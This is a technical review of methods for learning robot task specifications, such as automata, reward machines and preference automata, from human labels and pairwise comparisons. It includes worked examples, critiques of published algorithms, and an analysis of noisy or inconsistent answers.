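The learner first asks the robot's owner to compare P and Q, and she prefers P. This removes "visit a dryer before the first recharge", which accepts Q and rejects P, and leaves the other four candidates. Preferring Q would have removed the third and fifth candidates instead, and answering "equal" would have removed the last three.

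Next, she labels R as acceptable, which removes "nothing is acceptable" and "never enter water". Finally, she labels Q as unacceptable, which leaves only the correct rule. Two labels can't always separate five candidates, because they have only four possible outcomes. The comparison removes one candidate, and two well-chosen labels can always separate the remaining four.

### Finding an automaton with a SAT solver

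Because a program cannot list billions of automata this way, Shah and colleagues turn the search into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that meet a set of constraints. They extend an encoding from Heule and Verwer's 2010 paper *Exact DFA identification using SAT solvers* and later work by Ulyantsev and colleagues.

The encoding first arranges all the event sequences in a tree, where sequences that begin the same way share a path. Routes P and Q give a tree with five nodes: the empty sequence, "recharge", "dryer", "dryer, water" and "dryer, water, recharge". The solver then colors the nodes with k colors, one for each state of the automaton. If two nodes have the same color, the nodes they reach on the same event must also share a color, because each state of a DFA has only one next state for each event.

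In this tree, both the empty sequence and "dryer, water" continue with "recharge". If these two sequences had the same color, P and Q would end in the same state, and the automaton would have to accept both or reject both. Because P is labeled acceptable and Q unacceptable, the automaton needs separate states for a robot that has just been in water and one that has not moved yet.

Two kinds of variable express this. The variable x(v, i) is true if sequence v ends in state i, and z(i) is true if state i is accepting. A label fixes the value of z for whichever state the sequence reaches. If the person prefers v to w, the encoding adds this constraint for every pair of states i and j:

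if x(w, j) and x(v, i), then z(j) implies z(i).

If w reaches an accepting state, v must reach one too. The automaton that the comparison removed breaks this constraint because Q ends in an accepting state and P ends in a rejecting one.

With three states, each strict comparison adds nine constraints, but the three with i = j are always true. An "equal" answer adds the constraints in both directions, and a "cannot compare" answer adds none. A comparison is weaker evidence than two labels because the solver can satisfy it by sending both sequences to the same state.

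To find the smallest automaton, a program can start with k = 1 and increase k until the solver finds a solution.

### Choosing the next question

Shah and colleagues assign a penalty of *a* to each label and *b* to each comparison, and aim for a low total penalty. Finding the best sequence of questions would take too long, so the learner instead selects at most α surviving candidates and a small set of trajectories that includes, for each pair of these candidates, at least one trajectory on which they disagree. From this set, it chooses the label question that would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case, and then the comparison question that would do the same. In the experiments, α is 2 and the set contains at most four trajectories.

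The learner then has to choose between the two questions. It gives each one a loss:

loss = (cost of the question ÷ larger of a and b) × (candidates left ÷ candidates before).

Two advisers use this loss to recommend a question. The pessimistic adviser scores each question by its worst answer, excluding "cannot compare", which never removes anything. The historical adviser uses the average loss from earlier questions of the same type, which should help it adjust to, for example, a person who finds most pairs incomparable. Each adviser turns its losses into probabilities, so the question with the higher loss still has some chance of being asked. Exp4, a standard algorithm for such choices, gradually gives more weight to the adviser whose recommendations have led to lower losses. In the long run, its loss is not much worse than that of the better adviser alone.

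However, the loss as printed can favor a useless comparison over a useful label. Suppose two candidates remain, a label has a cost of 8, and a comparison has a cost of 1. A label that removes one candidate has a loss of 8/8 × 1/2 = 0.5, while a comparison that removes neither has a lower loss of 1/8 × 2/2 = 0.125.

This happens whenever a label costs more than twice as much as a comparison and removes half the candidates. The historical adviser uses the same loss, so a long run of useless comparisons would not make it switch to labels. Dividing the cost by the share of candidates removed would solve this, because a question that removed nothing would then have an infinite loss.

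### What the termination result guarantees

Shah and colleagues state that, with probability 1, the learner identifies the correct specification after finitely many questions. The main reason is that the advisers never rule out asking for a label. Since the losses lie between 0 and 1, the chance of a label question in any round has a fixed minimum. If the learner turns losses into probabilities using the standard softmax formula with temperature 1, this chance is at least 27%, so the chance of going 20 rounds without a label is at most about 0.2%. Each label that separates two candidates removes at least one of them, and only finitely many automata are no larger than the correct one.

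The result puts no limit on the number of questions, so it doesn't show that a person could answer them all in an afternoon. It also doesn't show that comparisons save any effort, because the proof relies on the labels. The result also assumes that the answers are correct and that the correct specification is among the candidates, which fails if the robot's owner cares about an event that nobody listed.

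Someone also has to tell the learner when it has finished, because a larger automaton can always agree with every answer so far and differ on a trajectory the person hasn't seen. In the experiments, a program that knows the correct automaton does this by answering equivalence questions, but a person would struggle to check an automaton against every possible trajectory.

Shah and colleagues suggest a final test on additional trajectories instead. The owner would have to label 59 random trajectories to have at least a 95% chance of catching an automaton that is wrong on more than 5% of the trajectories the robot will encounter. That is far more than the learner needed to find the automaton in the robot experiment.

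### The robot experiment

In the full task, the robot starts with the fixed rule about lava and recharging and only has to learn the rule about drying off. The fixed rule determines the answers to some questions, so the learner doesn't have to ask them.

Shah and colleagues used the same costs as in their experiment with time limits and distances, and a program again gave the answers. Its preferences were random but designed to satisfy the membership assumption, which a real owner's preferences might not. When the learner proposed a wrong automaton, the program returned a random route that the proposed automaton and the correct one classified differently.

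As the cost of a label rose, the learner requested fewer labels but asked more questions in total. Each time the cost doubled, avoiding one label took an average of 2.03 additional comparisons, slightly fewer than the 2.4 in the earlier experiment. The paper shows the numbers of label, comparison and equivalence questions at each cost only in a bar chart, with an axis that runs to 40.

Shah and colleagues compare their learner with L\*, Angluin's classic algorithm, which uses only labels and equivalence questions. Not counting questions that the fixed rule could answer, L\* needed 11 labels and two equivalence questions. The new learner also needed two equivalence questions. When each label counted as 4 units of effort, it used fewer than 11 labels but asked more questions overall. L\* would therefore be the better choice if every question took equal effort. Shah and colleagues note that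 their learner could also take its label questions from L\*.

### When comparisons cost more than they save

The appendix gives exact averages for the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small automata for testing learning algorithms. Here the simulated preferences were more informative than random ones. Of two rejected sequences, for example, the program preferred the one that took longer to reach a state from which it could no longer be accepted. Of two accepted sequences, it preferred the one more likely to still be accepted after two more events.

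The table shows the results over 20 trials when a label cost 8 and a comparison cost 1. The last two columns are calculated from the averages and leave out equivalence questions, which were equally frequent with and without comparisons.

| Language | Labels without comparisons | Labels with comparisons | Comparisons | Cost without comparisons | Cost with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
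| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

Comparisons more than halved the total cost for the fifth language but increased it for the fourth and seventh, even though each comparison cost only an eighth as much as a label. The weakness in the loss formula may be partly responsible, because the formula favors useless comparisons at exactly this cost ratio. Shah and colleagues say that the choice of questions could be improved. When labels and comparisons cost the same, adding comparisons increased the total cost for all seven languages.

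Larger automata can also require many more questions. The fourth language forbids more than two zeros in a row. Shah and colleagues varied this limit from one to four, which gives automata with three to six states. With a label cost of 8, the six-state version needed an average of 23.6 labels and 218.6 comparisons. Participants in the driving study thought fifty comparisons were a lot.

The number of states alone doesn't determine the effort, though. Learning a 40-state automaton that counts the length of a sequence took only 18.7 labels and 7.8 comparisons at equal costs. It also took 22.6 equivalence questions, whose counterexamples supplied much of the information. A person who couldn't supply those counterexamples would probably have to provide far more labels and comparisons.

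### From a learned automaton to a readable formula

The drying rule is easy to write as a formula: "always, if the robot enters water, it does not recharge until it has visited a dryer, or does not recharge again at all". The last clause is needed because Wet is an accepting state, so a route may end before the robot has dried off. As with the idle robot arm, the learner needs a label for such a route to know whether the owner allows it.

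A solver numbers the states instead of giving them names such as "Dry" and "Wet". A reader has to work out what each state represents by following the transitions, which is hard in a large automaton. In *Learning DFA Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues address this by learning several small automata that must all accept a trajectory. They argue that people often think of a specification as a list of separate requirements. In the robot task, a single automaton for both the fixed rule and the drying rule needs five states if the robot may keep moving after it recharges. Two automata with three states each are easier to read because each expresses one rule.

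The counting automata in the previous experiment have no equivalent LTLf formula. A learner biased toward small automata could return such an automaton even when the person had a simple formula in mind.

An automaton also has no robustness value, so it can classify two routes as acceptable but can't show which one the owner prefers, even if she compared those two routes during training. The learner uses her comparisons only to separate acceptable behavior from unacceptable behavior. To rank the acceptable routes, an expert could write the learned rule as an STL formula and fit weights to the same comparisons.

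### Learning reward machines from comparisons

A reward machine is an automaton that gives rewards based on what has already happened. For example, it could reward a robot for delivering coffee only if the robot has picked some up first. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes REMAP, an algorithm that learns reward machines using comparisons in place of the labels in L\*.

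L\* fills in a table with beginnings of sequences as rows and endings as columns. Each cell holds the label of the combined sequence. If two beginnings have different rows, they must lead to different states. For the drying rule, "recharge" is acceptable and "water, recharge" is not, so a robot that has been in water is in a different state from one that has not moved.

REMAP puts an unknown in each cell of a table and uses comparisons to sort all the sequences in the table. When two sequences compare as equal, it treats their unknowns as one. Once the rows define a complete automaton, a constraint solver finds values for the unknowns that respect the order. REMAP then makes an equivalence query to check the automaton. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a sequence and its correct value.

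REMAP uses the goal assumption instead of the membership assumption, so the answers give the learner more information. But if the only possible values are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", someone who prefers one acceptable route to another breaks the assumption. REMAP also doesn't allow "cannot compare" as an answer.

In return, REMAP has firmer guarantees than the framework of Shah and colleagues. It finds the smallest correct automaton after at most n + r − 1 equivalence questions, where n is the number of states and r is the number of possible values. For the drying rule, that is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than m × n², where m is the length of the longest counterexample. With counterexamples of up to three events, the paper's formula allows up to 180 sequences for this rule. If REMAP needed all of them, sorting them would take at least 179 comparisons.

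Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 simulated tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail in an office or making tools in a simplified version of Minecraft. REMAP always learned the correct machine when it used exact equivalence questions. They also ran each task 100 times with a version in which the answerer checked each proposed machine on random sequences. This version learned the correct machine more often when the answerer checked more sequences. Programs gave all the answers, so these tests don't show whether people can answer consistently enough.

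*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (2024) also combines comparisons with equivalence questions, for automata whose outputs are quantities. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn reward machines from a robot's states and its policy. They can ask for longer versions of a trajectory, but don't use comparisons. Rahmani and Fu learn an automaton from comparisons, but its purpose is to rank several goals.

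### Searching over formulas

No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to search over the syntax of temporal logic formulas directly from comparisons. One difficulty is that, as *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* notes, a formula's structure is less directly connected to behavior than an automaton's. In an automaton, two beginnings that require different continuations must lead to different states, and the table in L\* relies on this.

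Its learner instead lists all LTLf formulas up to a given size and keeps those that fit the labels. It then compares its current best formula with a rival and looks for a sequence on which they disagree. If one exists, a teacher labels it, which rules out at least one of the two formulas. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without querying the teacher. If the list contains the correct formula and the learner checks every rival, it is guaranteed to find that formula without equivalence queries.

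In tests on 36 formulas with a simulated teacher, this learner always succeeded when it compared all rivals. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence was possible, and 2.5 more when a simulated environment restricted the sequences. The lists contained up to 5.1 million formulas. The teacher could also give hints in ordinary language, and correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%.

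Comparisons would fit easily into this method, because the learner could discard formulas that contradict a comparison just as it now discards those that contradict a label. The learner would still need some labels, but it would return a formula that a person can read, so nobody would have to translate an automaton.

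## Learning several goals and the order among them

One line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior is sometimes too coarse. In the garden example from Rahmani and Fu, the robot bee has a limited battery, cannot pollinate in the rain, and must stay put whenever it meets a bird. It will often miss the best outcome, so it also needs to know what its supervisor thinks of the others. As described earlier, she has four goals, listed here from best to worst, except that she cannot compare the middle two:

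- "Tulips first": pollinate tulips, then at least one other kind of flower.
- "Tulips only": pollinate tulips and nothing else.
- "Other first": pollinate at least two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids.
- "Minimal": pollinate nothing, only daisies or only orchids.

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, explain that tulips matter most because they don't live as long as the other flowers. They write each goal as an LTLf formula. For example, "Tulips first" is "(no daisy and no orchid) until (a tulip and, from the next step on, eventually a daisy or an orchid)".

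A single formula can only be satisfied or violated, so it cannot distinguish four goals. A single score can at best give "tulips only" and "other first" the same value, which implies more than the supervisor said. Suppose she slightly prefers a version of "tulips only" that finishes before the rain. If the two goals were equally good, she would also have to prefer this version to "other first". If she can't compare the two goals, she may be unable to compare this version with "other first" either.

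According to Rahmani and colleagues, such gaps may arise because people have to answer with too little time or information, or because two outcomes have no common basis for comparison.

### Preference automata

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022) introduced the preference automaton for this kind of preference in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*. It reads a word like an ordinary DFA, but instead of accepting states it has a finite set of ranks, a function that gives each state one rank, and a partial order on the ranks. Under a partial order, two different ranks may be incomparable, but they can't be equally good.

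To compare two words, the automaton reads both and looks up the ranks of the states where they end. The order between these ranks determines whether one word is strictly better, the two are equal, or they cannot be compared.

The garden needs six states, as the following table shows.

| State | Goal | Next: tulip | Next: daisy | Next: orchid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start) | minimal | T | D | O |
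| T: only tulips so far | tulips only | T | TX | TX |
| D: only daisies so far | minimal | X | D | X |
| O: only orchids so far | minimal | X | X | O |
| TX: tulips, then another kind | tulips first | TX | TX | TX |
| X: another kind first, then a second | other first | X | X | X |

Three of the states belong to "minimal". They have to stay separate because the same next flower can lead to different goals. A tulip leads to "tulips only" from the start state, but to "other first" from D.

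### Choosing a plan with a partial order

The weather and the bird make outcomes uncertain, so each plan gives the bee some chance of ending in each goal. Rahmani and colleagues (2024) study three ways to compare such plans. The two invented plans below show how these three ways differ.

| Goal | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tulips first | 40% | 45% |
| Tulips only | 20% | 15% |
| Other first | 20% | 15% |
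| Minimal | 20% | 25% |

The "weak" order compares plans by how likely they are to achieve each goal or a better one. The bold plan does better for "tulips first", by 45% to 40%, and the plans tie at 60% for both middle goals. The "weak\*" order compares plans by how likely they are to avoid each goal and everything below it. The plans tie at 60% for the middle goals, but the cautious plan does better for "minimal", by 80% to 75%. The "strong" order requires the preferred plan to do at least as well on all these probabilities, so neither plan is preferred to the other.

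Under each order, the planner treats these probabilities as separate objectives and searches for a Pareto-optimal plan, in which no probability can rise without another falling. Someone still has to choose one of the three orders, and here choosing "weak\*" instead of "weak" reverses the result.

### Why finding the smallest automaton is hard

Many preference automata can fit the same comparisons, and a learner would ideally return the smallest. Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any preference automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons. A program can therefore check a proposed automaton quickly, but no efficient method can find one for every set of comparisons unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

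Checking is the easy half of the proof. A program runs both words of each comparison through the automaton and looks at their ranks.

The other half starts from a problem about ordinary DFAs that Gold proved NP-hard in 1978. The problem is to decide, given some words to accept, some words to reject and a number k, whether a DFA with at most k states can classify them all correctly. The proof turns this problem into comparisons in which all the words to accept are equally good, all the words to reject are equally good, and every word to accept is better than every word to reject.

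If a suitable DFA exists, giving its accepting states a high rank and its other states a low rank produces a preference automaton that fits these comparisons. Conversely, any preference automaton that fits them must give all the words to accept one rank and all the words to reject a lower one. Making the states with the higher rank accepting and all others rejecting produces a suitable DFA of the same size. A fast method for preference automata would therefore also solve Gold's problem.

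The comparisons in this proof need only two ranks and never use "cannot compare", so the difficulty already exists in ordinary DFA learning, without a partial order.

### Grouping words and merging states

Rahmani and Fu's algorithm adapts RPNI, a 1992 method for learning DFAs, which builds a large automaton from the examples and then merges its states. This avoids searching through all small automata.

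The algorithm first links every two words that the person called equal. Words connected by a chain of links form a group, and each group becomes a rank. The example has three groups, which the paper colors:

- Blue contains aa, bb and aabb.
- Orange contains a, aba, abb, baa and bbb.
- Green contains ba, abaa and abbb.

Next, the algorithm orders the groups. One strict preference between members of two groups is enough to order them. Blue is above orange because bb is better than abb, and green is above orange because ba is better than a. The algorithm also adds any order that follows by transitivity. Neither step orders blue and green, so they are incomparable.

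Neither step uses "cannot compare" answers. The algorithm treats two groups as incomparable whenever it finds no order between them, even if nobody asked about them.

It then builds a prefix tree, with one state for every prefix of a word in the sample. The example has 15 states, including one for the empty word. A state has a color if its word appears in a comparison. The empty word, b, ab and aab appear only as prefixes of other words, so their states have no color yet.

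Finally, the algorithm goes through the states in what the paper calls lexicographic order, with shorter words first and words of equal length in alphabetical order. It tries to merge each state with the earlier ones, one at a time, and keeps the first merge that works. If a merged state leads to two different states on the same letter, those two must also merge, because the automaton must be deterministic. If this chain of merges would combine states of two different colors, the algorithm rejects the original merge.

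The first attempt, merging a with the empty word, fails. The letter a leads from the empty word to a and from a to aa, so a and aa would have to merge too, but a is orange and aa is blue.

Merging aa with the empty word succeeds. The letter b leads from the empty word to b and from aa to aab, so b and aab merge. Another b leads to bb and aabb, which are both blue and can also merge. The merged state takes its color from aa, so the empty word becomes blue even though nobody compared it with anything.

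| State | Rejected merges | Accepted merge | Further merges this forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | empty | none | |
| b | empty, a | none | |
| aa | | empty | aab with b, aabb with bb |
| ab | empty, a, b | none | |
| ba | empty, a, b | ab | baa with aba |
| bb | | empty | bbb with b |
| aba | empty, a | b | abaa with ab |
| abb | empty | a | abbb with ab |

Four states remain.

| State | Words merged into it | Rank | Next: a | Next: b |
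|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty (start) | empty, aa, bb, aabb | blue | a | b |
| a | a, abb | orange | empty | ab |
| b | b, aab, aba, baa, bbb | orange | ab | empty |
| ab | ab, ba, abaa, abbb | green | b | a |

This automaton tracks only whether a word has an odd or even number of a's and of b's. It ranks every word, including those not in the sample. States a and b have the same rank but remain separate, because another a leads to blue from state a and to green from state b.

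### When the sample contains enough information

Rahmani and Fu call a sample characteristic if it meets four conditions. The conditions depend on the first word, in the algorithm's order, that reaches each state of the true automaton. In the example, these words are the empty word, a, b and ab.

1. Each of these first words, and each of them with one more letter, is the beginning of some word in the sample. Every transition then appears in the prefix tree.
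2. If a first word and one of these one-letter extensions lead to different states, the sample contains an ending that reveals the difference. For a and b, the ending "a" works, because aa and ba are incomparable.
3. At least one word in the sample ends in each state.
4. The answers, together with everything that follows from them by transitivity, give the correct relation between every two words in the sample.

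Given a characteristic sample, the algorithm always returns the smallest automaton equivalent to the true one. Its running time is at most cubic in the total length of the words and in the number of comparisons. The NP-completeness result holds for samples in general but not for characteristic samples.

Such guarantees come from work on identification in the limit, where the classic guarantee is that a learner given more and more correct examples eventually reaches the right answer and keeps it. The guarantee here is weaker because a new word can violate the fourth condition. For example, if the person adds that aa is better than b and says nothing else about b, then b has no "equal" link to the orange group and becomes a group of its own. It can then no longer merge with bbb, and the algorithm returns the wrong automaton until the person calls b equal to an orange word. The learner also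 cannot check whether its sample is characteristic, because the conditions refer to the automaton it is trying to find.

The fourth condition accounts for many of the comparisons needed. Linking n words into r groups takes at least n − r "equal" answers. For 200 garden words that cover all four goals, that is 196, plus four strict answers to order the goals. The learner doesn't know the groups in advance, but if it chose its own questions, it could compare each new word with one word from each group found so far. This would take at most four questions per word, or fewer than 800 in total. Rahmani and Fu use random pairs and leave choosing questions to future work.

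### The garden experiment

In the experiment, a program generated sequences of tulips, daisies and orchids. At each step, it added one of the three flowers or stopped, each with a probability of 25%. Rahmani and Fu drew ten samples of each size and compared each sequence with either a third or half of the others. The answers to these comparisons came from the garden's true automaton, not from people.

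| Words | Characteristic, a third compared | Correct automaton, a third compared | Characteristic, half compared | Correct automaton, half compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The counts fit the theorem, and a few samples that were not characteristic also led to the correct automaton. Adding words did not reliably help when the program compared only a third of the pairs. With 300 or more words, all but one of the violations were of the fourth condition, so the samples were usually enough to determine the structure of the automaton but not the right group for every word.

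Rare goals may be the reason. Suppose a sample contains five words with only tulips. If each pair has a one-in-three chance of being compared, the "equal" answers connect all five words 33% of the time. With a one-in-two chance, this rises to 71%. When the answers don't connect all five, the algorithm splits "tulips only" into several ranks.

Computing time was a smaller problem. On an ordinary Core i7 computer, computation on the largest samples took an average of 29 seconds with a third of the comparisons and 40 seconds with half.

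Smith and Wang, in *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks*, test a related method with real human feedback. They infer a weighted automaton from pairwise preferences and use it to guide a simulated robot in Minigrid. Because a weighted automaton tracks progress through a task with numbers, their results do not show whether people can supply the thousands of consistent three-way answers used in the garden.

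### What one wrong answer can do

Rahmani and Fu assume that the sample comes from an unknown preference automaton, which makes every answer correct, and they do not discuss noise. The examples below show what their algorithm would do with one wrong "equal" answer.

In the two-letter example, suppose the person calls aa and ba equal, although the true answer is "cannot compare". This one answer joins the whole blue group to the whole green group. The states a and b can now merge, because aa and ba no longer have different colors. The remaining merges reduce the automaton to two states, one for words of even length and one for words of odd length. The algorithm gives no warning, even if the person has correctly answered "cannot compare" for every other blue and green pair, because those answers have no effect.

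In the garden, the damage depends on which goals the wrong answer joins.

| Goals joined | Effect on the order |
|---|---|
| Tulips only and other first | They become equally good |
| Tulips first and tulips only | Tulips only moves above other first |
| Tulips first and other first | Other first moves above tulips only |
| Minimal and tulips only | Tulips only moves below other first |
| Minimal and other first | Other first moves below tulips only |
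| Tulips first and minimal | The order contains a cycle |

The cycle appears because the joined group contains the best and the worst words, so earlier answers put it both above and below the two middle goals. A partial order does not allow this. The paper has no rule for this case, but a program could at least detect it. The other five mistakes leave a valid order, but four of them add a false preference between the two goals that the supervisor could not compare.

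The algorithm ignores a wrong strict answer between two equal words if other "equal" answers still connect them, because the words stay in the same group. But one wrong strict answer between two incomparable groups puts one group above the other.

Large samples make these mistakes harder to avoid. With 200 words and half of the pairs compared, the person gives about 10,000 answers. If she wrongly answers "equal" once in every 10,000 comparisons on average, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 63%.

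A simple check would catch many of these errors. After forming the groups, a program could look for strict or "cannot compare" answers between two words in the same group. Any such answer means something is wrong. If only a single "equal" answer connects two large parts of a group, that is the obvious answer to ask about again.

The guarantees of REMAP, Hsiung et al.'s learner, also depend on a consistent teacher. Methods for ordinary DFAs can tolerate some errors. Chen et al. (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, estimate the rate of wrong answers during learning, but their convergence proof still requires perfect answers to equivalence queries.

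## Collecting answers and handling noise and contradictions

A single wrong "equal" answer can spoil a preference automaton, and anyone who compares dozens of rides will make a few mistakes. Better questions prevent some of these mistakes, but the learning algorithm must also handle the rest.

### Choosing pairs a person can tell apart

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, given only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 m/s. Asking its owner whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s would halve this range if she could answer reliably, but she can't see the difference, so her answer is little better than chance.

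In their driving study, Karagulle and colleagues screened out hard-to-distinguish pairs in advance by keeping only pairs of trajectories whose Euclidean distance exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold by hand at the point where the differences became hard to notice. This is easy to do, but two trajectories can be far apart in Euclidean distance and still feel the same to a passenger.

Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when she gives it. The following table, calculated for this report, applies this measure to a learner with two equally likely candidate scores. It uses the Bradley–Terry model and measures uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

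| Score difference under each candidate | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| +1 and −1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| +5 and −5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| +5 and +4 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The third pair is the best question because the candidates predict different answers and the person finds it easy. The fourth is also easy, but both candidates predict the same answer, so asking it gives the learner almost no information.

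The last column shows volume removal, an older and popular way to choose questions. It scores questions only by how evenly the predicted answers split, so the first three pairs get the same score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is always among its highest-scoring questions. They argue that the method works in practice only because its search usually gets stuck before finding this useless solution.

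### Ties, repeated questions and fatigue

If a questionnaire forces a choice between two rides that feel the same, the passenger must guess, and the learner treats her guess as a preference. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add an "About Equal" option. How the learner can use this answer depends on its assumptions. Under the robustness assumption, the learner should treat "equal" as meaning that the scores are close, because requiring an exact tie would rule out nearly all weights.

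Repeating some questions shows how consistent a person's answers are. Karagulle and colleagues asked each participant all of their stop-sign questions twice, and every method they tested was worse at predicting the answers of less consistent participants. However, repeating questions takes time, and long questionnaires are tiring.

Waiting for comparisons also tires people. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had 15 people train a robot arm. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, so participants waited about 11 minutes in a session of 15 comparisons, and several complained. One also found it hard to tell what they were being asked to compare. Choosing pairs from a fixed set of recorded trajectories avoids most of this delay.

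Another option is to get more information from each question. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, the learner gained as much from a ranking of three trajectories as from a choice of the best of five.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a stopping rule. They subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. If the penalty is 0.2 bits, for example, the pair with a gain of 0.16 bits isn't worth asking about. Someone has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a minute of the passenger's time is worth.

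### Are comparisons more reliable than labels?

Shah and colleagues justify using comparisons partly by saying that people answer them more accurately than they label single trajectories. They cite Palan and colleagues, whose paper doesn't support that claim. Palan and colleagues say comparisons are more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. Their participants struggled to control a robot arm from a keyboard, and none of them labeled trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable.

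The later paper *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also contrasts comparisons with noisy demonstrations. Shah and colleagues cite Burton and colleagues (2021) and Phelps and colleagues (2015) as well, but these papers compare relative judgements with ratings on a scale, which are not yes-or-no labels either.

Comparisons may still be more accurate than labels, but that probably depends on the question. A passenger can easily reject a ride that nearly hits a pedestrian, but choosing between two almost identical rides is hard. Asking the same people to label and compare rides twice would show which answers they repeat more often. Until someone does this, accuracy is a weak reason to prefer comparisons.

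### Four reasons why answers may not fit

When no weights fit all of a passenger's answers, there are four common explanations, and each calls for a different response.

She may have made random slips, for example by pressing the wrong button. If she answers again, she will often correct herself.

A person's answers may form a cycle, in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A score can order at most two of these three pairs correctly, because any score that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

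A cycle can come from a mistake or from the way she chooses. Suppose she prefers the faster of two rides unless the slower one keeps a gap at least 2 m larger. Three rides have top speeds of 12, 11 and 10 m/s and gaps of 3, 4 and 5 m. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the gaps differ by only 1 m. But she prefers the third to the first, because its gap is 2 m larger. She would give the same answers every time, so asking again wouldn't remove the cycle.

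A respondent may prefer a trajectory that violates the formula, such as one with a rolling stop, over one that satisfies it. Her answers can then be consistent even though positive weights can't reproduce them.

Finally, the formula may be unable to express her order even though all the trajectories satisfy it. The check for rank-realizability concerns this problem.

| Problem | If she answers again | What to do |
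|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Her answers often change | Repeat doubtful questions, and expect some errors |
| A stable cycle | They stay the same | Accept at least one error per cycle |
| Preference for a violation | They stay the same | Keep the rule and set the answer aside |
| A formula that can't express her order | They stay the same | Add a condition or rewrite the formula |

Cycles reveal only some slips. If she has a true order among three rides and slips independently with probability ε on each pair, her answers form a cycle with probability ε(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, this is 9%, although the chance of at least one slip is 27%. In the remaining cases, her slips produce a consistent but wrong order. If fifty pairs contain a hundred different rides, no cycle can appear, because each ride is compared only once.

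### How accurate can predictions be?

Repeated answers show how well any learner could do at best. The calculation here is original. It assumes that every question has a correct answer and that the person answers incorrectly with probability ε each time, independently of their other answers.

Two answers to the same question agree if both are correct or both are slips. The probability of this is

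(1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

If an annotator gives the same answer both times to 82% of repeated questions, her error rate ε is 0.1, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Even a learner that predicts all her true preferences correctly would match only 90% of her new answers, because the other 10% are her errors. In general, if she agrees with herself at a rate of a, the highest expected accuracy on her new answers is (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

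| Answers that agree | Slip rate | Highest expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 82% | 10% | 90% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 81.6% |
| 60% | 27.6% | 72.4% |

These ceilings are too high if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose she is certain about 64% of the pairs and guesses on the other 36%. Her repeated answers still agree 82% of the time, but nobody can predict her guesses better than chance, so the ceiling is only 64% + 18% = 82%. For any mixture of easy and hard pairs, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the value in the table. She can also seem more consistent than she is if she remembers her first answers.

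A small sample adds more uncertainty. If 41 of 50 repeated answers agree, the 95% range for the agreement rate is roughly 71% to 93%, so the ceiling in the table could be from about 83% to 96%.

The ceiling helps to tell whether errors come from slips or from a poor formula. If a passenger repeats 98% of her answers but the best weights order only 80% of her pairs correctly, slips can't explain the difference. The ceiling applies only to answers that weren't used to fit the weights, because a flexible formula can fit the slips in the answers that were.

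### Counting answers and dropping them

The simplest way to handle noisy or contradictory answers is to choose the weights that order the most pairs correctly, as Karagulle and colleagues do in their driving study. This is equivalent to ignoring the fewest answers needed for some weights to fit all the rest. Every answer counts equally, so a mistake on an easy pair does no more harm than a mistake on a hard one. A preference for a rolling stop doesn't affect which weights are chosen, because all possible weights disagree with it.

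Counting doesn't show how certain the result is, though. Many different weights may tie for the highest count, and if the learner returns one of them at random, its output doesn't show that there are others.

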